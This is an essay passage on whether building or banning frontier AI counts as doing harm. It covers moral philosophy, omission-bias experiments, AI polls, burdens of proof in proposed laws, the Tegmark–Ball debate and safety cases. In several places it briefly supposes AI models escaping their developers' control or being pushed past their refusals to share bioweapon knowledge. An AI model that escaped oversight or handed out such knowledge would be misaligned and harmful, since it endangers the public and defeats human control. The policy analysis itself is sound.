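4. Under the duty not to harm, saving one person doesn't make up for killing another. Suppose that rolling a pair of magic dice is equally likely to save a life or to end one, and pays the roller a dollar. Most believers in the duty would say that he must not roll.
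5. If the driver stays at home, distant deaths will still occur, but he will only have allowed them. He has a stronger reason not to do harm than not to allow it, and no equally strong reason to bring about benefits himself instead of letting them happen.
6. Distant effects far outnumber the foreseeable ones, so this reason outweighs the milk, and he should do as little as possible for the rest of his life.

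MacAskill and Mogensen think this conclusion is absurd and that something must be wrong with the ordinary view that leads to it. The philosopher James Lenman would block the argument by ignoring effects that nobody could foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that no sensible line separates foreseeable effects from unforeseeable ones, since a very unlikely effect can still matter if it is bad enough, as the case of the button shows.

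Another objection is that distant deaths come about through other people's free choices. MacAskill and Mogensen answer with the example of an arms trader who can sell weapons to a dictator, knowing that the dictator will use them to murder civilians. They say the trader should refuse, even though the dictator will do the killing and a competitor will supply the weapons anyway. If they are right that the sale counts as doing harm, a laboratory whose model helps a murderer has less of an excuse than it would have on Foot's and Woollard's accounts.

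Their preferred solution is to accept that people must devote themselves to improving the very long-term future, which gives them strong enough reasons to act despite the distant harms. This would make morality extremely demanding. It also wouldn't settle the dispute over AI, because developers and campaigners for a ban both say they are protecting the future.

### Unruh's reply

Unruh (2023) offers a less drastic solution in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*. She argues that when behaviour doesn't increase anyone's *ex ante* risk of suffering harm (the risk before anyone knows the outcome), the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. The driver's trip is as likely to save any particular person in the distant future as to kill them, so its distant effects give him no special reason to stay at home.

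The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that Unruh co-wrote appears to state her condition backwards. According to the entry, she holds that doing harm is harder to justify only when the behaviour doesn't increase anyone's risk. The stricter duty would then apply to the trip's distant effects but not to poisoning someone's dinner.

Unruh's actual condition separates frontier AI from the distant effects of shopping. People can describe how a model might kill them, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel thought rapid progress would make a catastrophe about five times as likely. Rapid progress raises the risk, so the stricter duty still applies.

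A developer could answer that AI will also make people less likely to die of cancer, so their total risk may fall. This answer helps only if total risk matters, rather than the risk of being killed by AI. Kamm's ambulance likewise lowers everyone's total risk of dying but raises their risk of being run over. Someone who thinks it would be wrong for the community to buy the ambulance should therefore consider the risk of being killed by AI on its own, while someone who would approve the purchase can let the developer subtract the lives it expects AI to save.

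The condition doesn't distinguish AI from driving, which also has foreseeable dangers. Driving to the supermarket makes a nearby pedestrian slightly less safe, so the duty not to harm applies to imposing that risk. The driver needs another justification, such as that the risk is tiny or that it belongs to a fair system in which most people share the benefits of driving. Frontier developers would find it much harder to offer either justification.

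Unruh's condition may also free a laboratory from the stricter duty if its system would replace a more dangerous rival's, since building it would then increase nobody's risk. The laboratory could defend its decision by pointing to the results. The arms trader's case gives some reason to doubt this. His sale doesn't increase the civilians' risk either, because they will face the same weapons whoever sells them, but it still seems wrong.

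### The risks of enforcing a ban

Restriction can kill people too. Barnett warns of wars to enforce a lasting ban. If a government bombs a foreign data centre and the conflict spreads, the government will have harmed the civilians who die, even if it thought escalation unlikely. Those civilians have as much right not to be put at risk as anyone a model might kill.

A ban arguably offers a fairer exchange than a laboratory does, because it would protect everyone from the same danger, including people in the countries it was enforced against. But it could be unfair if the countries with the strongest models kept them and forbade everyone else to catch up, since they would be protecting their lead as well as the world. Governments have their citizens' consent only in the sense that voters elected them, and they have no consent from the foreigners they might bomb to enforce the ban.

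The risks of enforcing a ban can also be counted in expected deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the risk by 2100 eight percentage points higher under rapid progress than under slow progress, a difference of at least 66 million expected deaths at today's population. A ban that turned rapid progress into slow progress would save about that many people. A 10% chance that enforcing it would start a war that killed 820 million people would cancel the gain. The risk of such a war might be much lower than 10%, particularly if the major powers agreed to the ban, but the ban's supporters need to include it in their estimates.

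Building frontier AI and restricting it could both concentrate power dangerously. A company or government that won the race to build superintelligence might be oppressive, and so might a worldwide enforcer of restrictions. If AI progress is rapid, the panel gives roughly a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. Saeri and colleagues' experts also listed the centralisation of power among the five risks that stay above 10% even with precautions.

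Unruh's condition applies differently to different restrictions. Inspecting a data centre or delaying a release is unlikely to lead to violence, so supporters mainly have to justify the loss of freedom and the delay in finding cures. A threat to attack another country's data centres increases the risk to people who live near them, most of whom have never trained a model, and it needs the same kind of justification as a dangerous release.

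## How people sort acts from omissions: experiments and polls

Much of the argument about building and banning AI relies on most people's reactions to cases about nets, trolleys and surgeons. Those reactions are useful evidence only if they respond to the facts of a case, and they are much less useful if they depend on how the facts are worded or which side a person already dislikes. Psychologists have tested both possibilities, mostly with questions unrelated to AI.

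### One epidemic, described twice

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked university students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. A group of 152 students read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another 155 students read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second offered a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of them chose the first programme, although under both descriptions it would leave 200 people alive and 400 dead.

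Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people measure outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, which wording can shift. They tend to play safe when they stand to gain and to gamble when they hope to escape a loss. Bostrom's reply that everyone also dies if nobody builds superintelligence may work this way. It presents ordinary life as a series of deaths, which makes a gamble to end them more attractive. Describing the same 8 billion people as alive and well makes caution more attractive.

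Wording usually has a smaller effect than it did in the disease problem, where it reversed the majority among Tversky and Kahneman's students. McDonald and colleagues (2021) pooled 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, on how positive or negative wording affects moral judgments. The average effect was 0.50 standard deviations, or 0.22 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish striking results. With an effect of 0.22, a randomly chosen person who read one wording would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who read the other about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if wording made no difference.

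### Vaccines that sometimes kill

Both options in the disease problem are programmes, so it doesn't involve a choice between acting and doing nothing. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, studied that choice to examine omission bias, the tendency to judge harmful acts worse than equally harmful omissions. About two dozen people imagined a flu that would kill 10 in every 10,000 young children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but might kill some children, and the participants gave the highest death rate at which they would vaccinate their own child. The average answer was about 5.5 in 10,000. A parent with that limit would refuse a vaccine that killed 6 in 10,000, and so accept the greater risk, 10 in 10,000, of losing the child to flu.

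The participants also said when they would support a law requiring vaccination. Their average limit was 5.75, not significantly different from the limit for their own child, so they gave no sign of sharing Sunstein and Vermeule's view that the distinction matters less when a government is choosing. The average limit rose to about 7.1 in a version where the vaccine caused no deaths itself but sometimes failed to stop the flu.

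If people will accept 5.5 deaths from a vaccine to prevent 10 from flu, as these answers suggest, they count a death they cause as nearly twice as bad as one they allow. By that rough ratio, a 1% chance of killing everyone would be worth taking if it ended all death about 29 months sooner, compared with 16 months if all deaths counted equally. But the ratio would probably be higher for AI, because the vaccine endangers only the child it protects.

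Ritov and Baron regarded the reluctance to vaccinate as a mistake. They imagined a choice between killing five people and letting ten die, with all the victims drawn at random from the same population. Everyone in that population is twice as likely to die if the person choosing does nothing, so everyone would prefer that person to act. This is a good argument about the vaccine, but it is less convincing about Kamm's ambulance, which may be wrong to use even though it also improves everyone's chances. Anyone who calls the preference for omissions a bias in every case is assuming that the doctrine of doing and allowing is false.

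American law has a similar asymmetry. Ritov and Baron pointed out that courts had held the maker of the Sabin polio vaccine liable because it occasionally caused polio. Nobody had sued the maker of the Salk vaccine, which was less safe on the whole because it sometimes failed to prevent the disease. An AI company can likewise expect lawsuits over damage its model causes but not over cures it never looked for.

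In related experiments, Ritov and Baron distinguished a preference for omissions from a preference for the status quo by asking about cases in which someone had to act to keep things as they were. People were reluctant to act whether acting would change things or preserve them. If the same is true of AI, omission bias counts against both a laboratory that builds it and a government that bans it. The bias favours a laboratory that voluntarily holds back and a government that leaves it alone, a combination neither side is campaigning for.

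### Doubts and replications

Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, questioned whether the vaccination studies showed either an omission or a bias. Critics have objected that vaccination is too complicated and emotional a subject for a clean test, and that researchers would do better to ask people simply whether they would vaccinate than to make them balance probabilities. Even Ritov and Baron wrote that most of their subjects showed no bias, though they thought the substantial minority who did could still influence public policy.

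Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated an older experiment about a tennis match. John, a club player, is due to meet the champion Ivan Lendl in a final. He knows that Lendl is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the club's salad dressing contains it. In some versions John recommends the dressing, and in another Lendl orders it himself while John keeps quiet. The 313 American participants each read only one version, so they couldn't compare John's act with his omission. Those who read that he recommended the dressing still judged him more immoral than those who read that he kept quiet, by almost half a standard deviation. They also thought he had caused more of the harm and intended it more, although in every version he hoped Lendl would get a stomach ache.

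*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, a meta-analysis of 21 samples, found an average omission effect of 0.45 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.14 to 0.77. Tests for publication bias gave mixed results. The effect was stronger when people judged or blamed others than when they made a decision themselves. *Is there an omission effect in prosocial behavior?*, a laboratory experiment on generosity, found no omission effect in people's choices.

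The same paper describes an experiment by DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban in which one player divided money with another. A selfish division would take effect if the first player did nothing, and players let this happen more often when somebody could punish them. They seem to have expected less blame for a selfish result they hadn't actively chosen. Ministers and company directors can expect the same, so they have a reason to describe whatever they prefer as leaving things alone.

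### When disapproval comes first

People may also call something an act because they already disapprove of it. In two experiments, Cushman, Knobe and Sinnott-Armstrong (*Moral appraisals affect doing/allowing judgments*, 2008) found that people are more likely to describe morally bad behaviour as doing than as allowing.

In *Unifying morality's influence on non-moral judgments*, Phillips, Luguri and Knobe repeated one of their cases with 399 people. In both versions, Dr Bennett disconnects an unconscious homeless man from a respirator, and the man dies. He could have lived for two weeks at most. In one version the doctor wants him to die with dignity, and in the other the doctor thinks "this bum" is wasting valuable time. Participants rated the case from 1 (the doctor allowed the man's life to end) to 7 (the doctor ended it). The average was 3.01 for the kind doctor and 4.54 for the contemptuous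 one.

Phillips and colleagues think that disapproval makes people consider what the person could have done instead. To test this, they gave 239 people the story of the kind doctor. Some summarised it, while others wrote about what else the doctor might have decided. The second group was somewhat more inclined to say that he ended the man's life (3.46 versus 2.90). Grace's list of technologies that people chose not to build could have a similar effect on readers, because it reminds them that AI companies have alternatives. An opponent of restriction could do the same to legislators by listing the dangerous products they have left legal.

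Rules affect these judgments too. In another of their experiments, a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, and the receptionist later has none left to write down an important message. On a seven-point scale, agreement that the professor caused the problem averaged 4.82 when professors weren't allowed to take pens, and 2.39 when they were. A ban on frontier AI might therefore change who seems to be the actor. A company that trained a forbidden model would look more like the cause of any harm than one that had trained the same model before the ban.

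None of these participants answered questions about AI. But if the pattern carries over, people who already dislike AI companies will tend to see building as the act, and people who already dislike regulators will tend to see the ban as the act. Either group would then be reasoning in a circle if it argued that the other side's choice needs a stronger justification because it is an act.

Consent may affect how people sort acts from omissions as much as disapproval does. A study excerpted on the blog Ethical Psychology looked at how people describe doctors' decisions at the end of life. Whether the patient had consented affected the choice between "doing" and "allowing" more than whether the doctor had acted, and among medical students and professionals only consent had an effect. People who complain that AI companies never asked them may also be using consent to decide what counts as "doing".

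Not all the evidence points this way. In *Intention, temporal order, and moral judgments*, Sinnott-Armstrong, Mallon and colleagues found that a person's intentions affected whether people thought an act wrong, while the order of its good and bad effects affected whether they called it a killing. They concluded that people don't base their moral judgments on whether they classify an act as a killing. If so, arguing over whether a laboratory or legislature did harm or allowed it may change few minds, because people can condemn either institution without settling that question first.

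### A cart, a rock and a third word

In these studies people mostly had to choose between two labels. Barry, Lindauer and Øverland, in *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, offered a third. They ran three experiments, each with 240 Americans recruited online. Each participant read one of eight short stories in which a cart rolls downhill and injures Tom. John either pushes the cart, fails to stop it, puts down a rock that prevents Tom from escaping, or removes a rock that would have stopped the cart. In half the stories John knows Tom will be hurt and could easily avoid it, and in the other half he couldn't have known.

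When participants could choose only between doing and allowing harm, 63% said that John did harm by knowingly removing the rock, but only 20% said so when he couldn't have known. The next table shows the answers of a new group who could also choose "enabling harm".

| What John does | Doing / allowing / enabling, if he knows | Doing / allowing / enabling, if he couldn't have known |
|---|---|---|
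| Pushes the cart | 80% / 7% / 13% | 33% / 13% / 53% |
| Doesn't stop the cart | 3% / 77% / 20% | 3% / 80% / 17% |
| Blocks Tom's escape | 33% / 13% / 53% | 7% / 17% / 77% |
| Removes the rock | 33% / 30% / 37% | 13% / 23% / 63% |

A ban that delays a cure is most like blocking Tom's escape with a rock, since both obstruct something that would have prevented the harm. A small majority of participants called blocking the escape "enabling", even when John knew what would happen. This supports the idea of a separate category, though not conclusively. Only 30 people read each story, and "enabling" beat "doing" by a single vote when John knowingly removed the rock. Philosophers agree that pushing the cart is doing harm, yet more than half of participants chose "enabling" when John pushed it innocently, perhaps because some wanted a gentler word for an innocent man.

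In the third experiment, participants rated whether John should compensate Tom, on a scale from 1 to 7. If John knew the danger, the average rating was 6.17 for pushing the cart, 6.00 for blocking Tom's escape, and 4.27 for failing to stop the cart. If he couldn't have known, it was 4.87 for pushing but only 2.60 for blocking and 2.63 for not stopping the cart. So participants treated blocking an escape like doing harm if John knew the danger, and like allowing harm if he couldn't have known.

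By this standard, a legislature that knew its ban would lead to deaths would owe patients nearly as much as if it had injured them, but it would owe them little if it could not have known. A developer whose model unforeseeably killed someone would still owe a good deal, like the innocent John who pushed the cart. But the John who knew about Tom could have avoided the harm without giving anything up, whereas both sides in the AI debate think their opponents' policy has drawbacks.

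### In defence of intuition

Some philosophers have concluded from the disease problem that the doctrine of doing and allowing is an illusion, and that killing may seem worse than letting die only because people see the first as a loss and the second as a missed gain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kamm answers with a case in which everyone stands to lose. Poisonous snakes are about to overrun a town, and a driver is taking five healthy people to hospital for a protective drug. The driver can arrive in time only by driving over a sixth healthy person who is blocking the road. All six are healthy, so death would be a loss for any of them, yet it still seems wrong to kill the one to save the five. Kamm's example shows that the doctrine doesn't depend entirely on whether people see a death as a loss or a missed gain.

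Kamm also denies that wording can change which behaviour really is doing harm, because the baseline is what would happen if the agent didn't intervene. In the AI debate, this gives each agent its own baseline. If a laboratory doesn't intervene, its model doesn't exist, and if a government doesn't intervene, the laboratory may build the model. Building and banning both depart from a baseline, so nobody has to decide whether AI progress in general is the normal course of events. But Kamm makes an exception for harms that something else would have caused anyway, which is awkward here because AI laboratories often have rivals ready to build the same system.

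Another philosopher, Colombo, objects that Kamm's baseline will reassure only people who already accept a particular account of the distinction between doing and allowing. Colombo still thinks that intuitions about the distinction can be trustworthy in general, even if wording affects borderline cases. Colombo sees the distinction as a useful rule of thumb for finding people who are especially responsible for a harm, one that works well in standard cases and less well in unusual or vaguely described ones.

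Almost everyone agreed that John allowed harm when he failed to stop the cart, whether or not he knew about Tom, while opinions changed most when he removed the rock. These results seem to support trusting the intuition that it is wrong to drive over somebody on the way to a rescue, but being much less confident about a ban on a model that might have led to a cure. The ban is an unusual case, and it stays vague until someone specifies the model and the cure.

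### What the polls can and can't settle

Polls on AI have the same problem with wording, and organisations with a stake in the answer often pay for them. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to hold back superintelligence until it is safe, released a survey with its 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. Mowshowitz summarises the result as "64% agreement on this, versus 5% supporting the status quo", where "this" is the policy the institute campaigns for. The remaining 31% were in neither group.

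A different wording might have removed the majority for holding back, but it probably wouldn't have created much support for the status quo. Suppose that opinions follow a bell curve and that a hostile wording shifted them by the average moral framing effect. The 64% in favour of holding back would fall to about 56% using McDonald and colleagues' corrected figure for that effect, or to 44% using the uncorrected one. Support for the status quo would rise from 5% to only 8% or 13%.

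The 2026 polls of Americans and of AI researchers also found widespread worry, but they don't show whether people regard building AI or restricting it as the act. Someone may support a ban because they see building as an act that nobody has justified, or because they accept that the ban is the act and think the danger justifies it.

Some people in the industry seem to have assumed that they needed the public's permission to build. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, recalled colleagues there saying that they had to sell the public on advanced AI, "otherwise they'll be angry and not let us build it."

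### An experiment with the default reversed

A better test would keep the facts about AI the same and change only which option is the default. Existing experiments could serve as models. *Revisiting the status quo bias* (Xiao, Piara and colleagues, 2021) repeated classic experiments on people's preference for whatever is already in place. In a bargaining game described in the paper on generosity, recipients punished selfish choices less often when the selfish option was the status quo.

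In an AI version, every participant could read about the same model, with the same chance of curing a disease and the same chance of killing bystanders. Four groups would then read different accounts of the law:

- Building is legal and stays legal unless parliament votes to ban it.
- Building is legal, but the law permitting it expires tonight unless parliament votes to renew it.
- Building is banned and stays banned unless parliament votes to allow it.
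- Building is banned, but the ban expires tonight unless parliament votes to renew it.

The expiry dates separate the status quo from inaction, which most studies of this kind combine. Participants would say whether parliament would be doing, enabling or allowing harm if the model was built, and then answer the same question for the case where it wasn't. As in the vaccination study, they would also give the highest risk to bystanders at which they would let the laboratory go ahead. A week earlier, they would have answered questions about AI companies and regulators, mixed with questions on other topics to hide the study's purpose.

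The researchers would need about 325 people in each of four groups, or 1,300 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 standard deviations between any two groups. If people's answers depended mainly on which law was already in force, either side could gain an advantage by getting its preferred rule passed first. If the answers depended mainly on what people had thought of AI companies a week earlier, calling one option the act would be little more than a way of opposing it.

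## Who must justify what, and to what standard

A law on frontier AI has to settle what developers may do while the danger is still disputed, who must provide the evidence, and how good the reasons for building or banning must be. People call each of these "the burden" and often assume that whoever is acting carries all three.

### Three burdens and one bacterium

The burden of justification is how strong a reason someone needs before a choice is permissible. Whoever bears the burden of proof must produce the evidence, and loses if there isn't enough of it. The default rule sets what people may do while the question is undecided.

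In a November 2025 debate with Tegmark, which Shapira published as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Ball gave an example that separates the three. A company called Lumina sells a genetically engineered bacterium that is supposed to prevent cavities. Customers brush it onto their teeth, and they and everyone they kiss then carry it for the rest of their lives. According to Ball, Lumina didn't have to consult the Food and Drug Administration, because the law counts the bacterium as a probiotic.

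If the bacterium turns out to cause a disease, the company will have done harm, partly to people who never bought anything. So the company is the actor and needs the same good reason to sell, whether the law calls the bacterium a drug or a dietary supplement. But the seller of a drug must produce evidence of safety and wait for approval. The seller of a supplement can usually start selling without approval, and the government has to prove the product unsafe to get it off the shelves. The health secretary can also suspend a supplement at once by declaring an imminent hazard. That changes the default from allowing sales to barring them, but the government must still prove its case afterwards.

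If the laboratory is the actor, it bears a heavier burden of justification. Whether it or the government should run the tests is a more practical question, as is whether the model should stay on a server until they finish. The laboratory has the model, the training records and the logs, so it can usually produce the evidence more easily than anyone else. Even someone who thinks the ban is the act could accept that as a reason to make the laboratory produce it. Whether to keep the model on a server in the meantime depends mainly on which mistake would be worse.

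The same comparison fixes how strong the evidence should be. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model by mistake is k times as bad as blocking a safe one by mistake, and that p is the probability that the model is dangerous. Releasing it has the lower expected cost if p × k is less than 1 − p, which means that

p < 1 ÷ (1 + k).

If k is 99, the chance that the model is dangerous must be below 1%. The duty not to harm can change k. A laboratory that counts a death it causes as ten times as bad as one it allows would raise k to 990, lowering the cut-off to about 0.1%. A government that thinks its ban would harm patients has a reason to lower k. But the formula doesn't determine who must estimate p, or what should happen until someone does.

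### When slowing AI feels like interference

Grace's remark that impeding someone else's project can feel as if it has "a higher burden of proof" than pursuing one's own conflates two questions: how strong a reason is needed, and who must supply the evidence. Impeding a project by force does need a stronger reason, but it doesn't follow that the person who objects must also supply the evidence. Someone who wants a neighbour to stop digging beside their shared wall is impeding the neighbour's project, but the neighbour has the plans and has hired the engineer, so is better placed to show whether the digging is safe. And a campaigner who tries to talk researchers out of working on AI uses no force, so needs no stronger justification than anyone else who argues in public.

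Grace also describes a double standard that has little to do with interference. People worried about AI met "mountainous challenges" in technical safety research with enthusiasm, but treated the difficulty of slowing AI down as a reason not to try. Some seemed to assume that a regulation was worthless unless it obstructed every dangerous project, though a technique that made most systems safer would be welcome even if a few developers ignored it. Requiring a regulation to obstruct every project makes more sense if a single uncontrolled system could kill everyone. Even then, an imperfect rule might buy time, and Grace complains that people were treating such finite benefits as zero.

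### How five proposals divide the burdens

The signatories of the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence want a ban that can be lifted if certain conditions are met. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 limits what the state may do to people who use computers. In November 2026, Amodei outlined legislation for frontier laboratories, and Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree to limit how far AI may exceed human ability.

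| Proposal | Treated as the actor | What someone must show | Standard | If nobody shows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Builders | That superintelligence will be safe and controllable, and that the public wants it | Broad scientific consensus and strong public support | The ban stays |
| Sanders and Casar's bill: superintelligence | Builders | Nothing would lift the ban | None | The ban stays |
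| Sanders and Casar's bill: other advanced AI | Builders | First the government sets up a department and rules, then developers satisfy it | Whatever the rules require | Development stays paused, or the developer gets no approval |
| Montana's law | The state | That a limit on computing is necessary and narrow | A compelling public interest | People go on computing |
| Amodei's outline | Laboratories | Laboratories assess risks and admit outside testers; the government decides whether to block training | The government's judgment of the risk | Training goes ahead, in some cases after a wait |
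| Altman and Brockman's proposal | Laboratories | That safeguards are adequate for the next limit | Adequacy | AI stays below the limit |

The Statement's signatories would lift their ban only once there was "strong public buy-in" and scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely. But nobody in particular has to produce that scientific consensus. Mowshowitz reads the Statement as meaning that anyone about to take a step with a substantial chance of creating superintelligence should make a strong case first. That would put the burden of proof on the developer, but a strong case is a lower standard than consensus, since a regulator could find a case strong while many scientists still disagreed.

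One of his readers asked whether any technology, from fire to the cellphone, had ever met the Statement's two conditions. Probably few met both before people started using them. Scientists often agree that a particular machine is safe enough, so the first condition isn't absurd. The second, public consent, is more unusual because it doesn't depend on evidence of danger. Even if every scientist thought superintelligence was safe, public opposition could keep the ban in place.

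An earlier open letter from the Future of Life Institute, in March 2023, called for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. If a pause has a fixed end date, nobody has to prove anything to end it, so it may end before anyone has learned whether the systems are safe.

Sanders and Casar use both kinds of rule. Their definition of superintelligence changed during September 2026. Their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill they introduced covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, and any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Evidence of safety would not make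 such a system legal; Congress would have to change the law.

The bill would immediately impose a pause on other advanced AI, which its summary defines as systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Developers would then need a charter from the department. They would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Casar told reporters that voluntary commitments, under which companies follow their own tolerance for risk, are "not how this works in any other industry".

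During the pause, though, a laboratory couldn't win permission however good its evidence was. Ending the pause would depend on officials. A president who wanted to stop AI could leave posts in the department empty, and one who wanted to speed it up could fill them quickly and approve weak rules. Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium is a warning about how such a pause can end. None of this is likely to be tested soon. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gives the bill little chance of passing a Republican-controlled Congress, though several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed it.

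The burden is most lopsided in the part of the bill on "precursor" traits. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, reports that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six traits that, according to the bill, "could lead to" superintelligence. One is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors had said that existing models "can automate research to build smarter AI", so by their own account the bill would outlaw systems that laboratories already run.

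Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, and Reason notes that the penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A developer would have the burden of proof when it asked for approval, but at a criminal trial, prosecutors would have to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt. They would have to prove only that the system had one of the traits, not that it was dangerous. The rule against possession could also stop researchers from studying the systems people most need evidence about.

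Montana's legislators instead presumed in favour of liberty and set a demanding standard of proof for restrictions. A state restriction on owning or using computers for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary" and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. American courts apply much the same test to laws that restrict speech because of its content, and such laws usually fail it. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model bills for conservative state legislators, has since published a version of the law for other states.

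Preventing extinction is surely a compelling interest, so a lawsuit over an AI ban in Montana would probably depend on the word "demonstrably". Lawyers might also argue about "lawful purposes", since the law would protect very little if the state could avoid it by making it unlawful to train a model. In any case, a state law can't stop Congress from passing a national ban.

Amodei's outline lies between these two. Laboratories would have to assess their models' risks, let outsiders test them and accept evaluators on their premises. The government could block risky training. Laboratories would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. So the laboratories would produce most of the evidence, but the government would have to step in to stop them. If it was slow or short of experts, they could proceed by default.

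By contrast, Altman and Brockman's proposal would require a laboratory to stay below the current capability limit unless it could show that its safeguards were adequate. Applying such a limit requires a way to measure how capable a model is. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Kaplan of Anthropic objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. If he is right, a laboratory could stay within a perplexity limit and build a far more dangerous model without having to show that its safeguards were adequate.

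### Approval before release, or liability afterwards

Tegmark and Ball argued about when a company should be held accountable for a model. Tegmark complained that the United States regulates sandwiches more than superintelligence, and he wanted an equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration for AI. Before releasing a powerful system, a company would have to persuade independent experts with no financial stake that its harms were small enough to accept.

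Ball first objected that a ban needs a legal definition of superintelligence, and that any definition would also cover useful systems. He expected that by about 2030 a model might solve long-standing problems in mathematics, speed up science and outdo every human lawyer and programmer without being dangerous. Tegmark answered that instead of defining superintelligence, the law could list outcomes that society won't accept, such as teaching terrorists to make bioweapons or overthrowing the government. Companies would then have to show that their systems were unlikely to cause those outcomes. Ball pointed out that this was a licensing system rather than a ban.

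Tegmark's main example was thalidomide, which he said had caused more than 100,000 American babies to be born without arms or legs. That figure is far too high, because Kelsey refused to approve the drug and so spared all but a few American children. The true history supports his argument better, because a regulator prevented a disaster by requiring the company to prove the drug was safe.

Ball preferred to let people release new technology unless they acted with "reckless disregard or gross negligence". Under this approach, if a system injures someone, the victim can sue. Courts gradually work out what counts as reasonable care, companies agree on standards, and governments eventually write those standards into law. Ball thought rules written before anyone has experience of a technology tend to be unrealistic and burdensome. Release is therefore the default, and the victim has to prove the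 case after the harm.

Tegmark asked whom the company would pay "if we're all extinct". Ball conceded that liability wouldn't help then, or in any disaster whose cost exceeded what the company owned. If a model helped someone start a pandemic that did $100 trillion of damage, a lawsuit would bankrupt OpenAI and leave most victims without compensation. Ball agreed that such extreme risks are a classic reason for public policy that goes beyond liability. Tegmark was happy to keep the liability system for most AI, including self-driving cars and drug discovery tools. He said learning from mistakes had worked for fire and cars but doesn't work for hydrogen bombs, because one mistake is too many.

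So they agreed in principle that the worst dangers need rules in advance, but Ball did not think those rules should target models. He compared that to regulating a restaurant's computers instead of the restaurant. For bioweapons, he wanted companies that make DNA to order to screen what their customers ask for, and he had worked on such policies in the White House. Screening makes sense for bioweapons because an attacker has to obtain physical materials, but it offers less protection against a model that breaks into computers or escapes its developer's control. The obvious physical bottleneck for those dangers is the supply of advanced chips, which Carlsmith describes as a significant source of leverage for anyone trying to restrain AI. Ball's preference for physical controls could therefore support limits on large data centres.

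Ball also worried that a regulator would go beyond preventing catastrophes. A general-purpose technology threatens many established businesses and professions, and they would use an approval system to block competition. He said he wouldn't be particularly concerned about the result if the Supreme Court had to vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, but he would be concerned if union representatives and other interested groups voted on whether a model might eliminate jobs. Tegmark agreed that this could happen, and said he would be content to begin with one light requirement, a good quantitative case that a system won't overthrow the US government.

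Ball also thought that regulators lock in the assumptions of their time. The FDA judges drugs by their average results in large groups, which he thought was a poor fit for modern treatments designed for individual patients, and he wanted the agency deeply reformed. He concluded that anyone proposing top-down regulation of this kind, for AI or anything else, faces "a high burden of proof". He didn't rule out that someone could meet that burden, and said he would be open to requiring guarantees from laboratories about their tests, depending on the details.

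Ball's and Tegmark's different estimates of disaster explain only part of their disagreement over policy, although Shapira, the host, thought their policies were "totally downstream" of those estimates. Ball put the chance that AI would take over and kill large numbers of people at around 0.01%, while Tegmark put the chance of losing control at more than 90% if nobody regulated superintelligence. If the disaster killed everyone, even a 0.01% chance would mean 820,000 expected deaths, which would justify a cheap and reliable check on new models. To reject such a check, Ball needs his arguments about how regulators behave in practice, and someone who thought the danger much greater could accept those arguments too.

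### What a safety case is

Tegmark used the term "safety case" for what a company would show the regulator. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. Britain has required one for offshore oil and gas installations since the 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The operator has to identify what could go wrong, explain what will prevent it and persuade the regulator.

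For a frontier model, the main claim might be that releasing it through an app won't help an amateur make a dangerous virus. The developer could support this by arguing that the model lacks the knowledge, that it has the knowledge but reliably refuses to share it, or that the company will detect and block people who try to extract it. Each argument needs its own evidence. Tests by expert biologists might support the first argument, and failed attempts by hired attackers to get past the refusals might support the second. The developer also has to state its assumptions, because an argument that relies on blocking users fails once someone steals or publishes the weights.

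Unlike passing a fixed list of tests, this requires the developer to explain why the results show that the system is safe. It also gives critics a specific argument to challenge, since they can accept a test result but deny that it supports the claim.

Carlsmith argues that the law should require safety cases from AI companies. If a flaw in a private company's safety case would create a meaningful risk of killing everyone, he thinks the case should be at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, and that it should be illegal to proceed unless a neutral third party certifies that the system meets clear standards. He adds that a basic function of the state is to solve coordination problems that private companies won't solve themselves. A lab that spends a year on its safety case loses ground to its rivals unless they have to do the same.

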